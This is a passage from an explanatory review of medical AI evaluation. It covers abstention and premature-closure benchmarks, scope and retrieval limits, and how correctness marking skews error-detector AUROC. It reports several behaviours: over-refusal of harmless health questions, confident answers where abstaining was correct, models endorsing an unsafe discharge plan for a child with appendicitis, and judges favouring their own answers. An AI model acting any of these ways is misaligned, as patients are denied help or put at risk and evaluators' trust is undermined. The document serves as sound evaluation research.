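| Prompting or training to decline | A standing instruction, or fine-tuning on examples, teaches the model to decline when unsure | The model also declines harmless questions |
| Scope filter | A separate program stops the COVID-19 question before the model sees it | The filter passes a dangerous question about eyes |
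| Retrieval limit | The system answers only if it finds a relevant passage in approved leaflets | A leaflet about a similar drug looks relevant |
| Clarifying question | The model asks which drops the patient uses | The model asks for details that would not change its advice |
| Referral | A nurse rings the patient | The nurse has no time for all the flagged cases |

The clinic can combine these methods, and a low confidence score can trigger any of them. The 2026 abstention experiments mostly test whether a model declines on its own when a question has no good answer. Most of these questions are altered versions of ordinary examination questions, so they are not necessarily OOD.

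### Adding an option to abstain

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) presents MedAbstain, a benchmark of 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question comes in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without a key fact, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose the fact whose absence would most hinder a correct answer and rewrote the question without it.

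The table shows results on AMBOSS when the models answered directly, without examples or written reasoning. The two accuracy columns refer to complete questions.

| Model | Accuracy, no abstention option | Accuracy, with the option | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, key fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 55% | 0.4% | 2% |
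| Phi-4 | 55% | 55% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 37% | 32% | 24% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 34% | 37% | 45% |

The two Qwen models abstained often, but almost as often on complete questions as on incomplete ones. They seem to have tended to pick the abstention option largely regardless of whether the question contained enough information.

The instructions probably discouraged abstention, because they stated that exactly one option was correct and included a request to make a best effort to select it. Without the key fact, GPT-4.1 still picked the original answer 60% of the time, so guessing was a sensible way to follow the instructions.

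The zero abstention rates for OpenAI's models also need checking. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano answered only 22% of the complete questions correctly, from an average of nearly seven options, yet it never picked the abstention option, even by chance. In the same setting, GPT-4o's published accuracy and set sizes are identical to four decimal places with and without the key fact. An error in processing the results could explain both findings.

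Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering the option to abstain increases models' uncertainty far more than removing the fact does. However, they measure uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets, which can grow simply because there is one more option to include. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step, its average set grew from 5.71 to 6.71 options, apparently because the sets contained every option in both cases.

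A small human check gives clearer evidence. Annotators judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of 49 questions with a missing fact. Qwen models abstained on only 5 of these 38, and on 2 of the other 11.

Ordinary exam scoring encourages guessing when a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 2026 radiology test that instead gives "I don't know" zero points and penalises confident wrong guesses. Claude Fable 5 led on the test's main measure, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, so a hospital's choice between them could depend on the scoring rule.

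### Removing the right answer

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) made abstention the only correct choice. They built MedQAbstain by removing the right answer from standard questions and adding the option "I abstain". They also framed abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences, to make the task less like an ordinary exam. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. Gaps in medical knowledge cannot explain that last result, because no amount of knowledge would justify answering a question the model has not seen.

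The wording of the abstention option greatly affects how often models choose it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA. They replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and varied the number of plausible wrong options (distractors) from one to three. On the JAMA cases with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20%. A random choice among the four options would pick the abstention option 25% of the time.

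These phrases do not mean quite the same thing. A model that has ruled out all three distractors may know the diagnosis, in which case "I don't know" would be false. But this does not justify choosing a distractor, as GPT-5.2 did in the remaining cases. Just adding "I don't know" to the list of options also made models choose wrong answers more often.

Adding distractors made both tasks harder. On the JAMA cases, each one lowered GPT-5.2's abstention rate three to four times as much as it lowered the model's accuracy when the right answer was present. Written reasoning raised abstention by 2 to 9 percentage points on average across the three datasets, but it cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10 to 13 points.

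Guo and colleagues summarise the problem in a measure they call the humility deficit:

humility deficit = accuracy when the right answer is present − abstention rate when it is absent

They report that the deficit generally grows with model size, but this does not imply that larger models abstain less. A tiny model that picks at random among four options has accuracy and abstention rates of 25%, so its deficit is zero. A model with 80% accuracy and 50% abstention is better at both tasks but has a deficit of 30 points. The abstention rates are more informative. On the JAMA cases, all four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) abstained less often than chance.

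### Would a patient or clinician ask such a question?

Patients do not usually give a chatbot a list of diagnoses to choose from. Removing the correct option from an exam question can also leave another reasonable answer. A model that picks the second-best treatment when the best is missing, for example, has not necessarily made a dangerous mistake.

However, real questions can have the same structure. A patient with a painful red eye may ask whether it is conjunctivitis or a stye when it is acute glaucoma, which can cause blindness within days. A doctor may ask which of two drugs to prescribe when neither is safe for the patient. In each case, the model has to reject both choices.

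Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested the same five models on exam questions and on more realistic ones. In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. On exam questions, they measured it as the false-action rate, which is how often the model chose an option when none was correct. The models could leave the answer blank, and the safety prompt told them to do so unless they were highly confident.

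The realistic questions included 861 conversations from HealthBench and 191 physician-written requests designed to provoke unsafe advice. For these, a judging model classified each answer as premature or not. Each cell shows the rate without a safety prompt, then with one.

| Model | MedQA, right answer removed | HealthBench | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
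| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, so the comparison between columns is now more useful than the percentages. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five on the MedQA exam questions and the best on the adversarial requests. The rank correlation between the MedQA and HealthBench rates is only 0.2 without the safety prompt, and the correlation between MedQA and the adversarial requests is −0.1. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a clinic should not choose an assistant by its false-action rate on exam questions.

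The researchers repeated the exam test on AfriMed-QA, whose questions come from more than 60 medical schools in Africa and reflect different disease patterns and resources. The dataset is OOD if US exams are the reference set. The false-action rates, which measure how often the models answered when they should have abstained, were almost the same, at 53% to 82% on AfriMed-QA and 55% to 81% on MedQA.

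### Incomplete and misleading requests

The overall HealthBench rates combine different situations. When a question lacked important details and might have been urgent, the models gave advice without suitable escalation in 5% to 36% of cases. When details were missing but nothing suggested danger, the models answered without asking for them in 73% to 96% of cases.

The higher range is less alarming than it sounds. In one of these low-risk cases, a patient described recurrent hand trembling. Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up care. With the safety prompt, it mentioned possible causes briefly, put a medical examination first and explained when to seek emergency care. The second answer scored far better on the physicians' criteria, but many patients would also have found the first useful. The ordinary prompt asked for a "clear, direct" response, which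 probably made clarifying questions less likely.

A more serious failure occurred in an adversarial case where a clinician described a five-year-old with fever and other typical signs of appendicitis, then asked for notes to discharge the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 supported the plan with and without the safety prompt, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Because the request includes all the information needed to see the danger, challenging the plan and calling for a surgeon is a better response than "I don't know".

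GPT-5.4 graded the answers for the main results, including its own. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it reasonably well (0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Clinicians wrote the criteria but did not grade the individual answers.

### Refusing harmless questions

A model can also be too cautious. A worried parent might ask the eye clinic's assistant how many atropine drops would be dangerous for a toddler to swallow. The question resembles a request for help poisoning someone, but a refusal could delay treatment. Unlike abstention under uncertainty, this kind of refusal can occur even when the model could answer correctly, because the request looks harmful.

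For *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,306 harmful health-related prompts and had the model Kimi K2 rewrite them as similar but harmless ones. They kept a rewritten prompt if at least four of seven moderation models judged it harmless, which left 31,920 prompts. On the hardest thousand of these, GPT-5 refused 67%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 47% and the medical model MedGemma 4B 48%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused 81%, while Qwen-Max refused almost none.

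These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models refuse ordinary health questions. The hard set contains only prompts that at least 10 of the 30 tested models had refused, so the average refusal rate had to be at least 33%, and it was about 42%. Some refusals may also have been justified, since up to three of the seven moderation models could have judged an included prompt harmful. People checked the categories of 196 of the original harmful prompts, but that check did not show that the rewritten prompts were safe.

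The differences between models are still informative because all the models received the same prompts, and they show that developers have made very different choices about borderline requests. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also describe a middle course called safe completion, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. The model gives the general part of an answer that is safe and leaves out details that someone could use to cause harm. A safe completion would tell the parent that swallowed atropine can be dangerous and advise calling poison control at once, without stating a toxic dose.

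### Missing information that does not matter

A model should not decline to answer whenever a detail is missing, because the remaining facts may be enough to determine the answer. For example, doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or brief loss of blood flow to the brain. A total of two or more means high risk, so a patient with atrial fibrillation who has already had a stroke is at high risk even if the question omits their blood pressure.

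Suppose a patient has had a stroke but her blood pressure is unknown. She already has two points, so she is at high risk either way. If a patient's only known risk factor is diabetes, all the other items are absent and his blood pressure is unknown, his total could be one or two, and nobody can classify him yet. In general, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow, and let T be the threshold. The case is decidable if

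S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) used this rule to build 94 cases from 16 clinical scores. They tested each model only on scores whose rules it could explain correctly. When given complete information, the eight models were nearly always right. The table shows how five of them did on incomplete cases, first with a plain prompt and then with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to admit uncertainty.

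| Model | Undecidable cases, correct | Decidable cases, correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% → 57% | 85% → 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% → 67% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% → 77% | 93% → 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% → 69% | 80% → 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% → 86% | 81% → 62% |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature judgments inevitably increases unnecessary abstention, based on a negative correlation of −0.45 across all combinations of model and prompt. But six of the eight models did no worse on decidable cases with the cautious prompt, which does not support the claim that the trade-off is inevitable. Each percentage is based on only about 20 to 30 cases, however, so small losses could have gone unnoticed.

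The most common error was replacing missing information with a plausible value, which accounted for 102 of 125 wrong answers when the models reasoned step by step. For instance, a model might treat a patient's blood pressure as normal because the notes do not mention it. Asking the models to check their own answers did not help.

The same rule can guide clarifying questions. The eye clinic's assistant should ask for a detail only if different replies would lead to different advice. If a patient asks "Can I stop my drops now?", the assistant needs to ask which drops and why. A patient who reports sudden loss of vision needs emergency care whatever drops she uses, so the assistant should refer her immediately and leave the questions to the hospital.

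### Answer rate against error rate

Each of these methods changes the answer rate and the error rate among the answers given. Suppose the eye clinic receives 1,000 questions, 100 of which lack a detail needed for a definite answer. When the assistant answers the other 900, it gets 10% wrong, and any definite answer to the 100 counts as an error.

The first two rows of the table use the average false-action rates that Handler and colleagues found on exam questions, 70% without the safety prompt and 48% with it. Four of their five models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on answerable questions, so the second row assumes that the assistant withholds answers to 1% of them. The third row shows a hypothetical assistant that withholds answers to a fifth of the answerable questions.

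| Assistant | Answer rate | Error rate | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 97% | 16% | 160 | 810 |
| Safety prompt | 94% | 15% | 137 | 802 |
| Very cautious, answers 30 incomplete questions | 75% | 14% | 102 | 648 |
| Perfect at recognising incomplete questions | 90% | 10% | 90 | 810 |

The safety prompt prevents 23 wrong answers but also withholds about 8 right ones, a trade-off that seems worthwhile. The very cautious assistant prevents another 35 errors but withholds 154 more right answers. The perfect assistant in the last row still gives 90 wrong answers, because those questions contain enough information to answer. Benchmarks that remove the right option or a key fact do not measure whether a model can abstain on such questions.

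### Limits on topic and action

A scope filter is useful partly because it does not depend on the model detecting when a question is beyond its limits. Maximin Lange, who tests language models on medical cases with colleagues at King's College London and MIT, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave recommendations for patients whose context they had not been trained on with the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case.

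The simplest filter is a small classifier that sorts incoming questions by topic. In the eye clinic, it could pass questions about glaucoma and cataracts and send the COVID-19 question to a general practitioner. Developers can test it directly because staff usually agree more easily on a question's topic than on whether an answer is right. But it would pass the question from the patient with asthma who needs a second glaucoma drop, because it is about glaucoma. It might also block a patient who reports chest pain after starting timolol, although the drug can affect the heart. A filter should therefore send possible emergencies to a person instead of rejecting them as off-topic.

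Developers can also restrict what the system can do. Suppose the eye clinic lets its assistant issue prescriptions, but only from a short list of drops for eye allergies. The assistant then cannot prescribe an opioid or a blood pressure tablet, no matter how wrong its reasoning is.

The assistant could still make mistakes within the list, such as mistaking an infection for an allergy or prescribing drops with a preservative that the patient cannot tolerate. The clinic could therefore start with close supervision and loosen it in stages. For example, a physician might approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions for the next 400 afterwards, and then check only a sample each week.

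The early stages include too few cases to rule out a low rate of serious errors. If the physician found none in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit for the true rate would still be about 3%. After 500 cases without one, it would be about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every serious error and that later patients resemble the early ones.

### Retrieval and the quality of the source

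Retrieval can limit an assistant to information from an approved collection, but it can also make the model more confident in a wrong answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 open models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement.

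Standard retrieval gave the models text from a single search of Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. Agentic retrieval searched in several steps and wrote a structured report, which all the models then received. For comparison, clinicians wrote short explanations that supported the right answer. In the table, a high-risk error means choosing an option marked as potentially harmful. Such an error counts as overconfident if the model's repeated answers also agreed strongly. All figures are averages over the models.

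| Information given to the model | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Overconfident risky errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Clinicians' explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

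Agentic retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval, but 37% of its errors were both risky and confident, compared with 24% for standard retrieval. One possible reason is that a misleading report leads every sampled answer to the same mistake. A clinic that withheld answers only when samples disagreed would miss many of these errors.

However, the two retrieval methods differ by only 2.3 points in overconfident errors, or four or five questions out of 200. In answers given without sources, the 15 most dangerous questions accounted for at least a third of high-risk errors, so a different selection of questions could change the comparison.

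The large gain from the clinicians' explanations is more robust, but no clinic could reproduce it, because the clinicians wrote them knowing the right answer. The gain is an upper limit on what good sources can achieve. The models also had to choose an option even when the retrieved text was irrelevant, so the experiment measures the effect of adding sources, not of declining to answer when good ones are missing.

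To decline in such cases, the system needs to test whether the collection covers the question. It can measure how similar in meaning the closest passage is to the question, and withhold its answer if the match is worse than for nearly all past questions that the collection did answer. With a collection of leaflets about eye drugs, the system would probably decline to answer the COVID-19 question.

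Checking only whether a retrieved passage is similar to the question could easily fail for a newly approved eye drop. If the clinic has not added the drug's leaflet to the system, the closest passage may give the dose of latanoprost, a different eye drop, and will still look very similar to the question. The system therefore also needs to check that the passage concerns the right drug and supports each claim in the answer. A program that tests whether one text follows from another can partly check this, although it may miss a small but important difference, such as a drug's name or strength.

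Retrieval could help the patient with asthma, whose question most detectors would not flag. The official leaflet for timolol drops warns against using them with asthma, and a search for the drug's name should find it. The model would still have to apply the warning to her, and it might not. The radiology models chose a wrong answer 6% of the time even when given the clinicians' explanations.

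## When right and wrong answers are mislabelled

The radiology test was easy to mark because every question had fixed options. When models write their own answers, an error detector's AUROC also depends on the correctness function, which labels each answer right or wrong, because any marking mistake gives an answer the wrong label. Most researchers use an automatic correctness function because physicians' time is expensive. The function's mistakes can determine which detector appears to work best.

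### How researchers mark answers

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer. This works for an option letter or a drug name but rejects almost every full sentence. Word-overlap scores are more lenient. The best known are ROUGE, which researchers developed for judging summaries, and BLEU, which they developed for translations. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If that series has k words, the answer has m and the reference has n, the score is

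ROUGE-L = 2k / (m + n)

An answer counts as right if its score reaches a threshold. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) lists recent experiments with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.

Suppose a patient asks the eye clinic's assistant how often to use latanoprost, and the reference answer is "one drop once a day".

| Answer | Clinician's mark | ROUGE-L | Mark at threshold 0.3 | Mark at threshold 0.5 |
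|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use one drop once a day, ideally in the evening, and wait at least five minutes before using any other eye drops" | right | 0.37 | right | wrong |
| "A single drop every evening" | right | 0.20 | wrong | wrong |
| "One drop twice a day" | wrong | 0.80 | right | right |

The wrong dose gets the highest score because it differs from the reference by only one word. No threshold would label all three answers correctly.

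BLEU and ROUGE-2 can also give very short correct answers a score of zero, because they count matching runs of words. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that widely used software returns zero if either text is shorter than the required run, which is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. The answer "latanoprost" would score zero even if the reference were identical.

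Embedding scores such as BERTScore measure how close the new answer is in meaning to the reference answer, but they still need a threshold for counting an answer as right. A judging model takes the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and labels the new answer right or wrong. In expert review, physicians mark the answers.

### Random and correlated marking errors

Santilli and colleagues worked out how marking errors affect AUROC. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share marked wrong that really are wrong. Suppose first that the errors are random, meaning that they are unrelated to the suspicion score among truly right answers and among truly wrong ones. AUROC compares pairs of one answer marked right and one marked wrong, and there are three possibilities:

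- Both marks are correct, with probability a × b. The detector then orders the pair correctly as often as its true AUROC implies.
- Both marks are mistaken, with probability (1 − a) × (1 − b). The pair is then backward and counts as correctly ordered with probability 1 − AUROC.
- One mark is mistaken, so both answers are really right or both are really wrong. The order is then a coin toss.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

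measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 scores 0.64. Both look worse than they are, but the better one still ranks first as long as a + b is greater than 1 and the test set is large.

Mislabelling can lower the measured AUROC substantially when few answers are wrong, as should be the case in clinical use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the correctness function mislabels a random 5% of both the right and the wrong answers. It then marks 140 answers as wrong, but 45 of these are right, so b is only 0.68. A true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.70.

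Marking errors are more harmful when they correlate with the detector's scores. If the correctness function tends to accept answers with low suspicion scores and reject those with high ones, regardless of whether they are right, the measured AUROC is too high. The opposite tendency makes it too low. The size of the distortion varies by detector, so the ranking of detectors can change. Santilli and colleagues reason that such a correlation must come from something in the question or answer that affects both the score and the marking. For example, unusual words could make a model less certain and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference answer.

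### An example with answer length

Length affects both word overlap and many suspicion scores. ROUGE-L falls as an answer gets longer, because the answer's length, m, is in the denominator. The probability of the whole answer also falls, so a suspicion score based on it rises with length.

In the fictional example below, one detector uses only answer length, and the other measures disagreement between sampled answers. The word-overlap function marks all the short answers as right and all the long ones as wrong.

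| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 5 | 8 | 22 | 30 | 6 | 7 | 24 | 28 |
| Disagreement score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Clinician's mark | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Word-overlap mark | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |

Scored against the clinician's marks, disagreement orders 14 of the 16 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.88, while length orders 8 correctly, which is chance. Scored against the word-overlap marks, length rises to an AUROC of 1 and disagreement falls to 0.56. Half the word-overlap marks in each group are wrong, so random errors at the same rate would have given both detectors an AUROC of 0.5.

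Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They tested eight suspicion scores on answers from four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, using seven correctness functions and four general question sets. Counting the tokens or characters in the answer was competitive when correctness was measured by word overlap or embedding scores, but ranked last when it was measured by judging models.

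Four annotators checked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B to test which marks could be trusted. The marks from Qwen2.5 72B, used as a judge, and AlignScore, a small model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with the annotators. Next came a version of ROUGE-L that ignores the answer's length and requires every word of the reference to appear in order. Most other word-overlap and embedding scores agreed poorly, and their agreement depended heavily on the threshold.

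The 450 questions covered general knowledge, not medicine. The annotators were fluent English speakers who were told to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. The check is therefore good evidence that a judging model can recognise a paraphrase, but much weaker evidence that it can assess medical advice.

### Results that depended on ROUGE

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much published detectors depend on word overlap. The experiments used answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, marked once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows AUROC on NQ-Open, a set of real Google search queries. Eigenscore measures how much the model's hidden states differ between sampled answers.

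| Score | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Eigenscore | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Length of the answer | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Answer length was the best predictor of error for both models when ROUGE labelled the answers, but semantic entropy was the best when the judging model labelled them. The paper reports that switching from ROUGE to the judging model lowered AUROC by up to 45.9% for perplexity and 30.4% for Eigenscore, both for Mistral on NQ-Open. These percentages are relative to the lower, judge-based AUROC. Relative to the original ROUGE-based values, the drops are 31% and 23%, which are still large.

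Mistral's long answers explain much of this. ROUGE marked only 8% of them as right, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 39%, so ROUGE must have rejected at least about four-fifths of the answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted. In another test, when the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers up to four times, which added no information, the AUROC measured with ROUGE rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The problem was smaller when the prompt included five examples of short answers. Perplexity's average AUROC for Llama was then 0.78 under both kinds of marking, but its AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open still fell from 0.80 to 0.63.

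Answer length does carry some real information about errors. With examples in the prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71, close to semantic entropy's 0.73. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that starts with an error adds more text to support it. A clinic should therefore require a compute-heavy detector to beat a word count, and it should evaluate both using correctness labels that do not depend on length.

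The researchers also had people mark 200 of the Mistral answers, deliberately choosing ones on which ROUGE and the judging model disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judging model scored 0.72 against the human marks and ROUGE scored 0.14. Because of how the answers were chosen, neither figure applies to a random sample of answers.

### A defence of word overlap on biomedical questions

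Some researchers still use ROUGE to grade biomedical answers. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a score that estimates how many distinct meanings the hidden states of ten sampled answers represent. They marked answers to BioASQ questions as right if ROUGE-L was at least 0.5. The score's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.86 for two Llama 2 Chat models and Mistral 7B, all from 2023.

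They defend ROUGE-L by comparing it to looking for keywords when grading a short-answer exam, and consider it reliable when there are many short correct answers. They argue that a harmless extra word can distort embedding scores, and that checking whether two answers entail each other would require another model. For long answers and conversations, they recommend more robust grading.

The argument about short answers has some merit, since the gap between ROUGE and a judging model narrowed when prompts encouraged short answers. The argument that judging requires running another model is weaker, because the same experiments already used one to compute semantic entropy. Wang and colleagues defend ROUGE with individual cases and do not report how often it agreed with people.

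One of their own cases shows how a small change in wording can change the mark. When asked which genes affect a patient's response to the blood thinner warfarin, Llama 2 13B answered "VKORC1 and CYP2C9", which was marked right. The reference lists twelve genes and proteins, so the answer could pass only if the software compared it with one entry at a time. Compared with "CYP2C9", the three-word answer scores 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5, which just reaches the threshold. Adding CYP4F2, which is also on the list, would have made the answer more complete but lowered its score to 0.4, a fail.

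The new score's lead over semantic entropy on BioASQ was between 0.002 and 0.025. A difference that small could easily come from the marking.

### Choosing a flattering correctness function

Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how much a researcher could gain by choosing the marking method after seeing the results. They compared 14 scores and counted how often each ranked in the top three across combinations of model and question set. For the baseline, they averaged the results from several judging models. They then chose the marking method that made each score look best.

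| Score | In the top three, baseline | In the top three, most flattering function |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

A researcher could produce this effect without meaning to, by trying a few common functions and reporting the one that gives the clearest result.

Using a model to judge answers leaves this freedom in place, because the marks vary with the choice of model, the prompt and random sampling. With a single judging model, the standard deviation of a detector's measured AUROC reached 0.04. At that level, an AUROC of 0.80 could have a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 0.88, which is wider than the gap between many competing detectors.

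As their main remedy, Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing the AUROC separately with several judging models and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Marking all the answers in their experiments cost about $40. However, random errors still pull the averaged AUROC towards 0.5, and averaging cannot remove mistakes that all the judges make. Of the 16 judge settings they list, 11 used models from the Llama 3 family, which may well make similar mistakes.

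They also recommend tasks that a program can check exactly, such as computer code with tests. In medicine, a dose calculation or a clinical risk score would qualify, but most questions from patients would not. Detectors can also be tested on questions known to be unanswerable or on deliberately scrambled text. This requires no marking of answers, but it does not test whether a detector finds wrong answers. They suggest summarising many tests with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their wins and losses. This makes it harder to draw a conclusion from one favourable test.

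The wording of the judge's prompt matters most when several answers are acceptable. One test asked models to write text that met certain requirements, which many texts could meet. Only the largest judging models ranked the detectors much as the exact check did, and only when the prompt presented the reference as an example instead of the expected answer. A judge of medical answers could fail in the same way by rejecting a suitable glaucoma drug because the reference names another.

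### How well judging models agree with physicians

Judging models can lack medical knowledge, so their agreement with people on trivia may not carry over to medical questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, marking instructions and models.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger tests. Ten physicians and nine judging models marked five models' answers to 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judging model with a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee on 640 answers to questions about eyes. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*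 measured preferences instead of correctness, having nine physicians and Qwen2.5 72B choose the better of two notes.

| Task | Judge and physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| German flashcards, correctness | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Eye questions, accuracy | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Eye questions, completeness | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Discharge notes, preferred version | 46–58% | 62–74% |

Chance is 0 in the first three rows and 50% in the last. The flashcard figures are for the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and for individual physicians compared with their colleagues' consensus. The eye-question figures compare the judge with the senior ophthalmologist.

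On short factual answers, a good judging model agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other. Completeness is harder to judge, which matters because an answer about eye drops can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the warning about asthma.

Specialist medicine is a harder test of a judge's knowledge. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had three specialists score answers to 25 questions about rare disorders of the lymphatic system. GPT-4's scores correlated with theirs at 0.76, compared with 0.33 for ROUGE-L and 0.36 for BLEU. Four open judging models reached only 0.51 to 0.61, so a clinic that ran one on its own machines to protect patients' privacy might get noisier scores. The judges did better when given a reference answer. GPT-4 had written those references, and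 although the specialists rated them highly, this may have given it an advantage as a judge.

A judge developed for one narrow task can do better. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* used 1,285 exchanges between Mayo Clinic patients and an assistant that answers questions about surgery and other procedures. The judge agreed with physicians on 93% of them but accepted about one in ten responses that physicians had marked wrong. If the judge's mistakes were random, the formula above implies that a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.75.

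Combining several judging models may help less in medicine than it did on general questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five models matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining models improved agreement only slightly.

### Errors that the judge and the model share

A judge that agrees with physicians on most answers can still distort the AUROC if its remaining errors are related to the suspicion score. Santilli and colleagues warn that this can happen when the same model computes the score and marks the answers. In the earlier calculation for semantic entropy, the true AUROC was only 0.80 because the detector missed consistent errors. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the assistant and marks every consistent error as correct, only the confabulations still count as wrong, and the measured AUROC rises to 1.

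Philipp and colleagues found evidence of milder partiality. Four of the five models that both answered and judged rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did. The judging models also rarely expressed uncertainty. As the questions became harder, physicians more often declined to mark an answer, but seven of the nine judging models declined at most about one time in 200.

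The eye clinic can reduce this risk by using a judge from a different developer and giving it reference answers written by clinicians. It should also have clinicians re-mark some answers with low suspicion scores and some with high ones. If the judge accepts a larger share of the wrong answers with low scores than of those with high scores, the measured AUROC is probably too high, even if the judge and the clinicians agree on most answers.

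## When test questions differ in length, format or topic

Tests of OOD detection do not require anyone to mark answers, because each question's label is the dataset it came from. Researchers usually choose one dataset as in-domain and another as OOD, compute a suspicion score for every question and report the AUROC. They want to learn whether the detector recognises unfamiliar subjects, but the two datasets almost always differ in question length, layout and authorship too, and a detector that responds to any one of these can score well.

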